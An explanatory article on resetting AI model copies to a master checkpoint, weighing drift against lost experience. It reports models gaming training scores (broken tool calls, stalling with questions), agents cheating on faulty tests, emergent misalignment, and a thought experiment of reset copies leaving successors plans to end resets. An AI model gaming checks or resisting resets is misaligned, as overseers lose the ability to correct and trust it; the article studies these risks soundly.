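# Resetting AI copies from a master checkpoint and the cost of discarding learned experience

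## What an AI copy learns and what a reset erases

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time. Companies now use these models for long jobs such as preparing tax returns, writing software and handling customer complaints. Since a model is a file, a company can run as many copies as its hardware allows, and all of them start out identical. Some copies keep learning as they work, and they diverge because each learns from different work. A company that wants its copies uniform again can reset a changed copy by discarding it and starting a new one from the original file. A reset removes any bad habits the copy had acquired along with most of what it had learned, and this causes nearly every difficulty in the subject.

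### Weights, checkpoints and training

A model consists mostly of numbers called weights, or parameters, which determine its output for a given input. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Composer 2.5, a programming model from the software company Cursor, has 1.04 trillion weights and uses about 32 billion of them to produce each token (a short word or a piece of a longer one).

A checkpoint is a saved set of weights, and anyone who has the file can start identical copies from it. Cursor, for example, built Composer 2.5 by further training Kimi K2.5, a checkpoint that another company had released. The master is the tested checkpoint that a company uses to make all its copies and can reset them to. A copy is a running instance of the master.

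Training changes a model's weights. In supervised fine-tuning, people collect examples of good work, and an algorithm shifts each weight very slightly to make the model more likely to produce those examples. In reinforcement learning, the model makes an attempt, something scores it (a test program, a user's reaction or another model), and the algorithm shifts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Because reinforcement learning favours whatever scores well and doesn't rely on examples somebody chose, it can produce behaviour nobody had thought of.

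For most of these systems' short history, training stopped at release. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues describe the usual assumption that the weights stay frozen and nothing carries over between conversations, so every instance responds to the same input with the same probabilities, regardless of the user or date. They argue that this assumption is quickly becoming outdated, along with the safety tests that rely on it.

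### Three places to keep experience

What a copy picks up at work can end up in its working context, in files outside the model, or in the weights.

A model's working context is the text in its context window. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a documentation page for its Claude models, defines this as all the text a model can refer to when it generates a response, including the response itself. The largest Claude windows hold a million tokens, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick* according to Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*. A model can learn a fair amount within that space. After seeing a few examples of an unfamiliar notation, it will usually keep to the notation for the rest of the session. But accuracy falls as the window fills, an effect Anthropic calls context rot. When the window is nearly full, the software has the model write a summary, which replaces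 the conversation. Some details are lost at that point, before any reset, and the rest of the context is lost when the session ends.

Samuel Knoche's essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this to anterograde amnesia, a condition in which patients keep old memories but cannot form new ones. Such patients manage by writing things down, and so do AI systems. In an example from Anthropic, a user states a preference on Tuesday and Claude writes a note. On Thursday the software puts the note into a new conversation ahead of the user's first message. The weights have not changed. Instruction files in a software project, searchable records of past cases, and libraries of reusable procedures work the same way. All of these are forms of external memory, and their weakness is that a note helps only if somebody wrote it and the software then finds it and puts it into the context.

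An AI copy can use experience stored in its weights without a retrieval step that might fail, and without the lesson ever having been put into words. But nobody can find the lesson by opening the weights file. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* gives the example of a hypothetical CodeBot whose weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. By month six, its weights differ from those of month one and from any that anyone evaluated.

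Resets come in two kinds. A context reset clears the working text and leaves everything else alone. A weight reset restores the master's weights.

| Where the experience sits | After a context reset | After a weight reset | Can a person read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working context | Lost | Lost, unless the operator saved the text and loads it again | Yes |
| External files | Kept | Kept, unless the operator also clears the files | Yes, if they hold text or code |
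| Weights | Kept | Lost | No |

The middle row causes the most confusion. A copy with freshly restored weights and its old folder of notes will read the notes and act on them, so it is not back in the master's state. In the notation of Pacchiardi and colleagues, z is the whole internal state of a system (its weights, its stored memories and the conversation so far). The system draws its output y from a probability distribution p(y | z, x), where x is the input. A frozen system always has z = z₀, the state at release. In these terms, a complete reset returns z to z₀, while a context reset or a weight reset returns only part of it.

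### Drift

Two copies that start at the same z₀ and meet different users will diverge, and most of that divergence is the purpose of letting them learn. Drift is an unintended change in a copy's goals or conduct away from the master's. For example, a customer-service copy has drifted if it grants more refunds because refunds end conversations quickly and quick endings score well, but not if it does so because the firm has changed its refund policy.

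Cursor's *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes two clear cases of a model learning to avoid penalties. Cursor trains its coding model by reinforcement learning on the reactions of live users. The model works by issuing tool calls, which are commands to read a file or run a program. Cursor at first discarded any training example that contained an invalid call, so the model learned to issue broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures then went unpenalised. The model also began to put off risky edits by asking users clarifying questions, because it was not penalised for code it had not written. Without intervention, the rate of editing would have fallen steeply.

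Both times, Cursor corrected the scoring and continued training without a reset, which is some evidence in favour of keeping copies. But these habits showed up in figures the company already collected, such as the share of responses that contained an edit. A change in how candid the model was about its own mistakes might not have shown up in any of those figures.

Drift can occur without a flawed score or a hostile user. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe a model that mentioned goblins increasingly often as its developer rewarded it for a "Nerdy" conversational personality. They also cite a more serious finding, emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produced bad behaviour in much broader settings. In both cases, training one disposition changed another that seemed unrelated. Drift can also be deliberate, and they imagine an attacker who sends a long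 series of harmless-looking chemistry questions, each slightly changing what the system will refuse.

### Bounded and readable updates

How worrying drift is, and how much a reset costs, depends a good deal on the kind of update a copy receives.

An update process is bounded if something limits how far the copy can move from the checkpoint that its developer tested. A maximum length on a notes file is a fairly tight bound. Weight training that continues for months, with each round starting from the result of the last, has no bound unless somebody imposes one. Updates are readable if a person can see what changed, as with notes in plain English but not changes to a trillion weights. Both properties are matters of degree. Ten thousand pages of notes are readable in principle, though perhaps nobody will read them. Some experimental memory systems keep their records outside the weights as arrays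 of numbers, which are no easier to read than weights.

Here, "bounded" refers to a system's distance from where it started. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026), a report on a customer-service model, uses the word differently. It calls its system bounded because every update is evaluated against fixed outside criteria and the system cannot rewrite the evaluation process. A system can meet that standard and still end up far from where it started after enough rounds.

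Readability is important to resets because it determines whether a person can undo changes selectively. If a copy has written forty useful notes and one bad one, a person can delete the bad one. Training doesn't record its changes as separate, readable items, so the dependable way to undo it is to restore an earlier checkpoint, which removes the good changes along with the bad.

### Three copies after six months

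Suppose a firm runs three copies of one master checkpoint. The tax copy prepares returns for accountants, the coding copy maintains the firm's software, and the customer-service copy answers complaints. A "copy" here may be thousands of conversations running at once, provided they share the same weights and files. Each copy has worked for six months and has a folder of notes, and the firm has occasionally trained each copy's weights on that copy's work. The copies began identical and now differ in ways the firm wanted and, quite possibly, in some ways it did not.

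The firm is imaginary, but all three copies have real counterparts, and the real ones keep their experience in different places.

*Building self-improving tax agents with Codex* (Srinivasan, Shamdasani and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that OpenAI and the holding company Thrive Holdings built for a network of more than thirty accounting firms. It processed 7,000 returns in a season. The system records what it proposed, what the accountant changed and what the firm filed. Recurring mistakes become tests, and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, then proposes changes to the program for engineers to review. At launch a quarter of returns had at least 75% of their fields correct, and within six weeks 86% did. The improvements that Srinivasan and colleagues describe are in code and tests that engineers can read, so resetting the underlying model's weights would not erase them.

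Cursor's coding model is close to the opposite case. Jackson and colleagues can release a new checkpoint as often as every five hours. For each one, they collect billions of tokens of user interactions, adjust the weights and check the result against a set of tests. At that pace, they could produce more than 800 checkpoints in six months. In one live comparison, the trained version's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. These gains are small, but the training runs continually, and a weight reset would erase all the gains it had produced.

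Customer service falls in between. Jiang and colleagues trained a model for Keeta, a food-delivery business of the Chinese company Meituan, first on records of the system it was to replace and then, after deployment, on its own failures. Before each round, they select only the failures that were the model's fault for training, and send faults in its tools or written procedures to the people who maintain them. They deliberately keep the business rules out of the weights and supply them as text, so a new refund policy needs no retraining. Over five rounds, the rate of bad cases found by inspection fell from 6.42% to 1.97%, compared with 4.60% for GPT-5.4, the model it was replacing. Going back to the checkpoint from before those rounds would therefore more than triple the rate and leave Keeta worse off than before it switched.

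Not every gain that follows deployment comes from experience, though. Fin, which sells customer-service AI and trains its models on past conversations with identifying details removed, reports 8.6% more confirmed resolutions for its newest model than for the previous one. The newest model also has a stronger base model, so part of that gain would remain even if everything the previous model learned in deployment were lost.

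The imaginary firm can reset its three copies. It would then have three instances of a system it has tested, but it would lose whatever its copies' weights gained over the six months. It must decide separately what to do with the folders of notes, since resetting the weights doesn't change them.

If an operator leaves three copies running without resetting them, they keep everything they have learned and continue to improve. But the master's test results describe the copies less accurately each month, and the operator now has three systems to test instead of one.

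The firm can instead consolidate before it resets, by putting what the copies have learned back into the master, testing the new master, and starting all three again from it. It might transfer the learning by collecting the best of the copies' notes or by training the master to imitate the copies. If this works, the new tax copy also has the experience of the other two. The risk is that the master picks up bad habits along with the skills, so a habit that only the customer-service copy had would spread to every copy the firm starts from the new master.

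## The argument for resetting copies and the first objections

The case for resetting copies predates large language models. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman made it for copies of brain emulations, which are hypothetical programs that imitate particular human brains closely enough to do those people's jobs. An operator could copy an emulation as freely as a model checkpoint. Shulman worried that copies with different experiences might come to want different things.

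### Shulman's argument

Every copy of a saved emulation starts with the same motives and loyalties, so an operator can learn about all the copies by testing a few. Shulman suggests exhaustive psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of the running software. The operator can discard the tested copies, so later copies start from the saved state with no memory of the tests.

The results describe a copy at the moment it starts. Its values may change after that, so Shulman proposes limiting how long it runs. Each copy works for a short period, then the operator deletes it and starts a fresh one from the same saved state. The copies agree to this in advance because they belong to what he calls a superorganism, a group of related emulations willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. The operator can then create any number of workers with the same known motives, and Shulman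 imagines armies, bureaucracies and police forces made up of them.

Resetting copies works only if their values change more slowly than they finish tasks. If a copy can finish a useful task in an hour and its loyalties hold for a year, resetting it loses little. If its loyalties can shift in the middle of a task, no schedule of resets will help much. Shulman doesn't estimate how fast values would change.

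Shulman also has an economic reason for short runs. People's output varies with tiredness, distraction and boredom, so an operator could save an emulation regularly, find the state in which it worked best, and copy that state for every short job. He thinks this might raise output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. If a job takes longer because the worker has to learn something first, the operator would let a copy learn, take a new snapshot, and make the short-lived copies from that.

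So Shulman never proposed to discard everything a copy learned. But nobody has tested the new snapshot. He makes this provision while discussing productivity, and when he turns to trusted motives he doesn't say whether the operator must repeat the tests after each snapshot. It seems that keeping what a copy learned would require another full round of testing, since the copy's values could change while it spends a month learning tax law.

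In one of his examples, forgetting is the purpose of the reset. Two countries that distrust each other could admit joint inspection teams if the inspectors regularly returned to a saved state, because neither side could then use what the inspectors had seen to plan an attack. A firm whose AI copy handles confidential tax returns might want resets for a similar reason.

### Hanson's objection

Robin Hanson, an economist who had been writing about emulations since 1994, replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that keeping a single version could greatly reduce innovation. Copies adapt to their different jobs, and there may be no easy way to merge them into one mind with all their adaptations. The operator would have to choose one version to keep, and the version with the best average across all jobs may be much worse at each job than that job's best version.

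Suppose the imaginary firm's three copies each score 90 on their own work and 50 on the other two kinds, and a fourth copy scores 70 on everything. The fourth has the best average, 70 against about 63, but if the firm made it the master, every job would score 20 points lower than it did with the specialists. Developers can now train one language model on the outputs of several specialists, so the objection is weaker for language models than it was for emulations.

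Hanson also doubts that values sit in a separate part of the mind. He takes Shulman to picture them as a small file that many copies could share at almost no cost. If values are instead mixed up with the rest of the mind, copies that adapt to different jobs may also develop different values, and finding and removing the differences may be expensive. Hanson accepts this because he expects property rights, contracts and trade to coordinate emulations with different values, much as they coordinate people. Such coordination doesn't much help a firm whose customer-service copy has started to mislead customers. If he is right about how minds work, a firm that keeps its adapted copies for their skills will probably keep some of the drift in their values too.

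He does accept resets on a smaller scale. In a note added to the post, he expects all the workers doing some range of tasks to be copies of one intensely trained emulation. For the firm, that suggests three masters, one for each kind of work.

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) forecasts an economy run by emulations, in which most of the work goes to "spurs", copies that start at the beginning of a workday and end or retire by its close. Spurs cut costs by roughly a factor of two or three but give up the chance to learn from their tasks, and Hanson evidently thinks this is worthwhile for most work. Most emulations in his forecast have a subjective age of fifty or more, so spurs start with decades of learning that some copy in each line had to live through. He also expects minds to grow inflexible as they adapt to particular surroundings, until younger ones outcompete them. An operator might then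 go back to an earlier state even if nobody's values had changed.

The factor of two or three is a forecast about human minds, so it is weak evidence about language models, which don't get tired or bored. Their nearest equivalent is context rot, which resetting the context fixes.

### Hourly resets with a library

In June 2011 Stuart Armstrong posted a related scheme, which he called a toy model, on LessWrong, a forum where AI is often discussed. The operator emulates an ethical and brilliant scientist, a "Gandhi-Einstein", and runs the emulation very fast, giving it the mission of taking over the world benevolently. After every hour of the emulation's own time, the operator resets it to its initial state. The emulation can leave information for its successor, but only as a virtual book or library. In effect, the scheme resets the weights and keeps the external memory.

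Armstrong's readers soon found problems, one of which was that each copy would spend more of its hour reading than the one before. If every copy adds notes that take two minutes to read, then after n resets a copy needs 2n minutes to read them all and has 60 − 2n minutes left for work. After thirty resets, a copy has no time left for work, and the whole series has worked for only fifteen and a half hours.

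A copy doesn't have to read everything, though. It can use an index, or run a predecessor's program without studying how it works. So useful work needn't fall to zero, as the reader supposed it would, but a copy can still use only what it can find and absorb in an hour, however large the library grows. Someone suggested lengthening the interval to a week, which would help but would also give the copy's values more time to change.

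Another reader asked what would stop a copy that came to dislike the resets from using the library to leave its successors a plan to end them. Each successor starts with the tested willingness to be reset, so the plan would have to persuade it. But the successors are identical, so an argument that persuades one will probably persuade most of the others that read it. If each hourly copy has a one in 10,000 chance of turning against the resets and writing a persuasive case, the chance that at least one does so in a year is 1 − 0.9999⁸⁷⁶⁰, or about 58%. Without the library, each lapse would end within the hour. People could read the library before passing it on, which should catch a plan in plain words, though perhaps not a disguised one.

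The strongest objection is that a reset doesn't undo changes to the world outside the library. If the emulation is useful, every fresh copy starts in a world that its predecessors have changed. Tests from when the emulation first ran can't guarantee that it will still accept resets under these new conditions. Restricting the library doesn't solve this, because a predecessor can leave information anywhere it can act. For example, the firm's coding copy has restored weights and an empty notes folder, but it still opens a codebase that its predecessor spent six months writing, with that predecessor's comments and shortcuts in it.

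### The moral objection

One of Armstrong's readers thought the resets amounted to mass murder. Another agreed, and would consider the scheme only because everyone else's lives were at stake. Someone else thought a reset was closer to surgery that removes some memories, since the same person starts up again at once.

Shulman had already offered a reply, noting that many people who have considered the question agree with the philosopher Derek Parfit that psychological connectedness (direct links such as memories) and psychological continuity (overlapping chains of strong connectedness) are what matter in survival, rather than personal identity. He cites a 2009 survey of philosophers about Parfit's teletransporter, which destroys a person's body and builds a functionally identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer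 that the person dies. On a view like Parfit's, replacing an emulation with a copy from the night before might be no worse than waking with no memory of a night of carousing. Other emulations might think of deletion as death but accept it, as a soldier might, provided that other copies took up their projects.

This reply is better evidence that some emulations would agree to resets than that resets are right. Shulman needs to show only that some would agree, because he expects the willing emulations to outcompete the rest. The comparison with a lost night also weakens as the interval grows, because a master saved six months ago lacks six months of the deleted copy's memories, while one saved last night has nearly all of them. This loss makes resets after long intervals both morally worse and more expensive.

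Consent is also complicated. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson points out that emulations can agree to the terms of their copies' lives before the copies exist, and in his book emulations think of a spur's end as something they choose not to remember. But the original gives this consent, and the copy may have changed its mind by the end of its run.

A reset doesn't have to involve deletion. Some of Hanson's spurs retire instead of ending, and an operator can archive a language model's changed weights before restoring the master's. This answers the objection only if storing a copy without running it is better for it than deleting it. For current models, the answer also depends on whether they have interests, which remains unsettled.

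### What carries over to language models

Shulman's point about testing carries over almost unchanged. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative writes that the evaluation of a model that learns in use has a "half-life". A complete reset makes the evaluation current again by restoring the version that passed the tests. That version isn't necessarily good, and any fault the tests missed comes back in every copy.

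An operator could instead keep testing the copies as they learn. The Initiative warns that the tests become part of what a model learns from, so it may learn to pass them instead of to be safe. An operator can avoid this by testing duplicates and discarding them, as in Shulman's scheme, but must do so for every copy that has changed. *Angles of Attack for Continual Learning Safety*, an essay on models that learn in use, recommends that people keep the ability to roll back updates and that models store their memories in a form people can read.

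The assumption about timing is much less secure. One of Armstrong's readers argued from experience that a stable, thoughtful person's values are unlikely to change much in an hour. Nobody has comparable experience with language models, so researchers have to measure how fast the models' behavior changes and what causes it to change.

### How experience changes conduct

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, produced emergent misalignment by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. On questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none. With GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned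 in this way, and neither did models trained on the same flawed code when the user had asked for flaws, for instance to teach a class. The apparent intent behind the code therefore seems to matter more than the code itself.

Betley and colleagues also tested whether stopping training early would prevent the misalignment. They trained another model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, on secure or insecure code and checked it every ten steps. After about 40 steps, the two versions began to differ in how likely they were to choose misaligned answers, but their performance on the coding task was still improving, so no simple stopping point would have kept the skill without the misalignment. The researchers built the dataset to contain flaws, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary work has this effect. But a coding copy that trains on its own accepted work could easily train on flaws that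 nobody noticed.

Self-improving agents are a case closer to ordinary work. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied models that train on coding problems they set for themselves. Over 200 training steps, the models' safety scores on a test of harmful requests gradually declined, although nothing in the method was meant to make them less safe. Resetting the weights would undo that decline, but not the one the researchers found in another experiment, where the weights never changed. They had an agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through software problems for three rounds and write down the strategies it had learned. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code without these notes and 54.4% with them.

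In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models memories of harmless tasks only, and all seven then carried out more harmful requests on each of three tests. On one test of web browsing, GPT-4o's rate rose from 37% to 51% as it built up memories. To check whether the added length alone made the model less careful, the researchers replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length, and the rate was 38%. They attribute the increase to the memories describing how to get things done but rarely when to refuse. Adding memories of refusals reduced the harm but made the agents turn down harmless requests as well.

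In tests of household tasks, Zhao and colleagues found that the rate of harmful actions rose sharply in the first stages of learning, then levelled off and never returned to its starting level. This is a problem for Shulman's scheme, because an operator who waits months between resets would catch the increase long after most of it had happened.

Agents' conduct can change even faster when they see one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test and told agents to report a problem they couldn't solve honestly. Among agents based on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, 7% cheated when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record of submissions,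 94% of them cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The effect depends heavily on the model, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

Two of Vaid's experiments effectively test a context reset. In one, agents continued in the same conversation to a new problem with an empty record. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on the new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. In the other, a fresh agent took over the new problem with only the first agent's notes, and the corresponding rates were 39% and 32%. Starting afresh cut the gap from 38 points to 7, even with the notes kept. This is good evidence for resets, although it covers only one model and one kind of task.

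The fresh agents did so well partly because their record was empty. In a separate experiment, a single accepted cheat in the record raised cheating by gpt-5.6-luna from 44% to 96%, so a fresh copy that opens its predecessor's record may start cheating just as quickly. Marking the cheat as rejected helps only partly. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat but left the cheats in the record, 59 of 172 agents that saw one still cheated. Vaid leaves open whether deleting rejected cheats would stop the spread. Until someone tests this, a firm that resets its coding copy would do well to clean up the code and records that the new copy will read.

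## Estimating the cost of discarded experience

When a firm resets its coding copy every week, each fresh copy repeats mistakes its predecessor had stopped making. How much the firm loses depends on how quickly a fresh copy can relearn what the old one knew, and on whether it gets the chance.

### What a reset costs

The most visible loss is the time a fresh copy spends performing worse than its predecessor. If the tax copy needs a month to regain its old accuracy, and accountants correct an average of twenty extra fields a day during that time, they make about 600 extra corrections because of the reset.

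Relearning in the weights also takes compute for another training run. A firm that kept records of the old copy's work can train a fresh copy on them immediately, and then it pays mainly for processors. Without those records, the fresh copy has to wait for similar work to come in, such as tax returns in the next tax season, and more compute won't shorten the wait.

Some of what a copy learns is useful in only one workplace. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argues that people underrate how much most jobs depend on such knowledge. His example is a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. A company could train a model to do this, but each lab prepares its slides differently, and building a separate training pipeline for every such task in every lab wouldn't be worth the money. In a later essay, *8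 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, he compares changing AI provider, once models learn on the job, to firing an employee who has months of context and training a replacement from scratch. Resetting a copy's weights has much the same effect. The loss is smaller when the knowledge consists of facts that a surviving notes file can hold, such as which client wants which format. But Patel argues that some skills don't fit into notes, just as a series of beginners couldn't learn the saxophone by reading one another's notes.

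The loss of rare lessons is the hardest to estimate. Suppose a company runs a thousand coding copies that learn separately, and within six months all of them have learned that the tests fail unless a certain setting is on. If the company resets one copy, the other 999 still have this common lesson and could supply it. Even without them, the reset copy will probably run into the failing tests within days, since every other copy did.

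Now suppose that only one of the thousand copies has discovered that the nightly backup skips files with very long names. At a rate of one discovery in about 180,000 days of work, a fresh copy working alone would take about 500 years on average to come across the problem again. A single event is a poor basis for a rate, but the wait is clearly long, and the lesson would be useful every day of it because the backup keeps skipping files every night.

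Losing a lesson that many copies have learned does little harm only if the company resets one copy at a time. If it resets all thousand together and saves nothing, the copies will repeat the same mistake a thousand times. An operator who saves only the lessons that many copies agree on before a reset will keep the ones that would have been easiest to relearn. But a lesson that only one copy has is harder to check, and it may be an error or a bad habit.

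### OpenAI Five and Rerun

OpenAI once measured the loss from discarding a trained system's weights and starting again. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, which played the team video game Dota 2 and beat the world champions in April 2019. During its ten months of training, the game's publisher changed the rules, and the researchers changed the code and enlarged the network. Instead of restarting after each change, the researchers fitted the old weights into the new design with little or no loss of skill, a process they called surgery and performed more than twenty times.

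Afterwards they trained a second system, Rerun, from scratch, using only the final version of the game, the network and the code.

| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | 10 months, including 180 days of actual training | About 2 months |
| Compute, in petaflop/s-days | 770 ± 50 | 150 ± 5 |
| Result | Beat the world champions | Won over 98% of games against the final OpenAI Five |

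A petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second. Rerun used about a fifth of the compute, became the better player, and was still improving when the researchers stopped it.

Rerun needed less training than OpenAI Five because the researchers had discarded only the weights. They still had the finished code and what they had learned from ten months of trial and error. OpenAI Five had spent much of its training on older versions of the game, while the researchers experimented with its settings. Berner and colleagues say that Rerun would have been impossible without the lessons of the first run. The estimate of a fifth of the original training therefore applies when people and code retain the method. Relearning would have taken far more training without them.

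Frequent restarts would have been impractical because the researchers changed something every week or two, and a restart took two months. They roughly estimated that training from scratch after each of twenty major surgeries would have extended the project from 10 months to 40.

A restarted system also does not always learn the same things in the same way. One item in the game, the Divine Rapier, falls to the ground when its carrier dies, and the enemy can pick it up. The original system encountered this item late in its training and had no trouble with it. In the retraining, the item was available from the start and could make the agents play worse and worse. They kept improving only when the researchers banned it. The researchers suspect the trouble arose because the agents encountered the item before they had learned to value the team's success over their own. A fresh tax copy that starts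 with the most complicated returns might have a similar problem.

Two months is also optimistic for most jobs. OpenAI (2019) estimated that OpenAI Five had accumulated about 45,000 years of play, or 250 years for each day of training. It gained experience this quickly because it could play against itself in thousands of games at once. Most jobs provide experience much more slowly, as in accounting, where there is one filing season a year.

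### What agents gain from time on the job

To find out what a reset costs a language model, researchers can run the same system twice, once keeping its experience and once starting afresh for every task. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, did this with six kinds of work, including forecasting sales and querying an unfamiliar database. They calculate the gain from experience as

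gain = (a − b) / (m − b)

where a is the average score with experience, b is the same system's score without it, and m is the highest possible score. A system that scores 55 with experience and 40 without it, out of 100, has captured a quarter of the available improvement. The best system they tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in context, captured 25.4%. In sales forecasting, its lead over the version without experience appeared by the third problem. In three of the six kinds of work, one of which was working in a codebase, it gained almost nothing, so a reset would have cost almost nothing either.

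Resets lower performance more when the work can't be guessed from general knowledge. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on twenty text games with hidden and often perverse rules. In one game, a player wins promotion by stealing a colleague's lunch rather than by working hard. Agents played each game five or ten times. Kimi K3 averaged 48.0 points when it kept the full record of its earlier attempts and 31.9 when the researchers cleared the record before each new attempt, while Claude Opus 5 averaged 48.2 and 36.6. On this evidence, a context reset reduces performance by about a quarter to a third, though Li and colleagues designed the games so that agents would need experience. Newer models also learn these games quickly. GPT-6 Astra, running in a coding program that let it manage its own notes, scored 23.8 points higher in its last few attempts than in its first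 few.

The gains from keeping experience vary widely across ordinary professional tasks. *ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on a hundred tasks in each of five fields, either resetting the agent before every task or letting its experience build up. Keeping experience helped in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and field. GPT-5.3-Codex's score rose from 0.38 to 0.62 in healthcare, but only from 0.731 to 0.738 in office work.

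Experience can also make an agent worse. In Fu, Mei and colleagues' *The Agent's First Day* (2026), agents spent two days in a simulated workplace, with the same types of task on both days and feedback in between. GPT-4o's score fell from 0.42 to 0.36 and DeepSeek-R1's from 0.36 to 0.33, although both improved slightly on hard tasks. The researchers found that an agent often failed at a different step on the second day, so its notes about the first day's failure did not help. These are old models, but resetting them overnight would have produced better overall scores on the second day.

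*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) comes closer to real jobs, with 120 series of five linked assignments that professionals wrote. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments. But every system kept its experience throughout, so the result doesn't show how much that experience helped. Feedback and a second attempt raised the typical system's pass rate by 5.3 points, though some of that gain must come from the second attempt alone.

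The speed of learning matters as much as the total gain, because a copy that learns everything useful in its first week can be reset often with little loss. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), agents wrote down working procedures while completing a long series of tasks in business software. On two of the three systems tested, the collection of procedures grew rapidly over the first third of the tasks and then levelled off. On one of those two, ServiceNow, the agent with the collection cost 43.7% less per task than one that started fresh each time, so a reset would also have raised running costs.

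### A model of the reset interval

A simple model can show how these quantities combine. It is this reference's own illustration, and its numbers are invented. The firm resets a copy every T days, and the model gives the copy's average net value per day:

V = G[1 − (1 − s)(τ/T)(1 − e^(−T/τ))] − dT/2 − r·dT/(1 − r) − c/T

G is the daily gain from full experience, and τ is the learning time, the time a copy takes to close about 63% of the gap between its present skill and full skill. Retained skill, s, is the share of learned skill that survives a reset through consolidation, and each cycle is assumed to start at sG. After t days, the copy's skill is therefore G[1 − (1 − s)e^(−t/τ)], and the first term of the formula is this skill averaged over the cycle.

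The next two terms are the cost of drift. Each day on the job adds d to the daily cost, so new drift costs nothing at the start of a cycle, dT a day at the end, and dT/2 a day on average. Retained drift, r, is the share of accumulated drift that survives consolidation. If one cycle starts with drift costing D a day, the next starts with r(D + dT). This starting cost levels off when the two are equal, at D = r·dT/(1 − r). Finally, c is the cost of one reset, which the firm spreads over T days.

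Take G = 100, τ = 20, d = 0.5 and c = 10.

| Retained skill | Retained drift | Days between resets | Average value per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 86 (best) | 55 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 12 (about the best) | 89 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 12 | 83 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 12 | 35 |

If a reset discards everything, the firm should wait about 86 days between resets, and even at that interval relearning and drift each reduce the possible gain by more than a fifth. If consolidation keeps 90% of the skill and none of the drift, the best interval falls to between 11 and 12 days. With consolidation, the exact interval hardly matters, since any from 5 to 24 days comes within a point of the best value.

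Retained drift can erase the gains from consolidation. With 12-day cycles and 90% retained skill, consolidation is worth less than discarding everything every 86 days once retained drift exceeds about 85%. The damage builds up slowly. At 90% retained drift, the first cycle starts without drift and is worth nearly 89, and the loss from carried-over drift takes seven cycles, or twelve weeks, to reach half its final level. A firm that judged its consolidation method on the first month's results would probably approve it.

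### What the model leaves out

Assuming that each cycle starts at sG can overstate the value of short cycles, because a copy may not have reached full skill when its cycle ends. If the new master keeps 90% of the skill the copy actually had, 12-day cycles eventually start at about 80 instead of 90 and are worth about 81 a day. The best interval is then about four weeks, which is worth about 86 a day. Consolidation still beats discarding everything by a wide margin, but the firm should do it less often.

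The model also represents skill as a single quantity that always recovers at the same rate. A consolidation method that keeps 90% of skill on average might keep every common lesson and lose every rare one, in which case the discovery about the backups wouldn't return even after two hundred days. More experience also doesn't always help. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of AI memory systems, describes a study in which a language model repeatedly rewrote its accumulated notes. The notes became more useful at first, then less, until the system did worse than it would have with no notes.

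Drift may not grow steadily either. In the household tests by Zhao and colleagues, most of it came early. If most drift returns within days of a reset, resetting every 12 days removes much less of it than the formula implies.

A more serious weakness is the assumption that every consolidation removes the same share of drift. With r = 0.9, each consolidation removes a tenth of the remaining drift, so the formula puts the best interval at about a day and a half, which raises the value from 35 to about 77. In practice, a method may remove the same kinds of bad habit every time and pass on other kinds whole. Drift that is passed on whole never levels off. If it makes up a tenth of new drift, its daily cost grows by 0.05 a day and passes 18 within a year, however often the firm consolidates. The firm could remove it only by going back to a master from before the drift began.

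The largest omission is rare, catastrophic drift. Suppose that each day a copy has a one in 100,000 chance of drifting into conduct that does 10 million units of damage, such as destroying clients' records. The expected damage is 100 units a day, which cancels the entire gain from experience. A firm that watched one copy for six months would have about a 0.2% chance of seeing this, so its estimate of d would almost certainly leave it out. Resets reduce this risk only if the danger grows with time since the last reset. If it does, the firm should reset much more often than the table suggests. If consolidation carries the danger into the master checkpoint, every new copy will start with it.

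## Restarting a training run from a clean checkpoint

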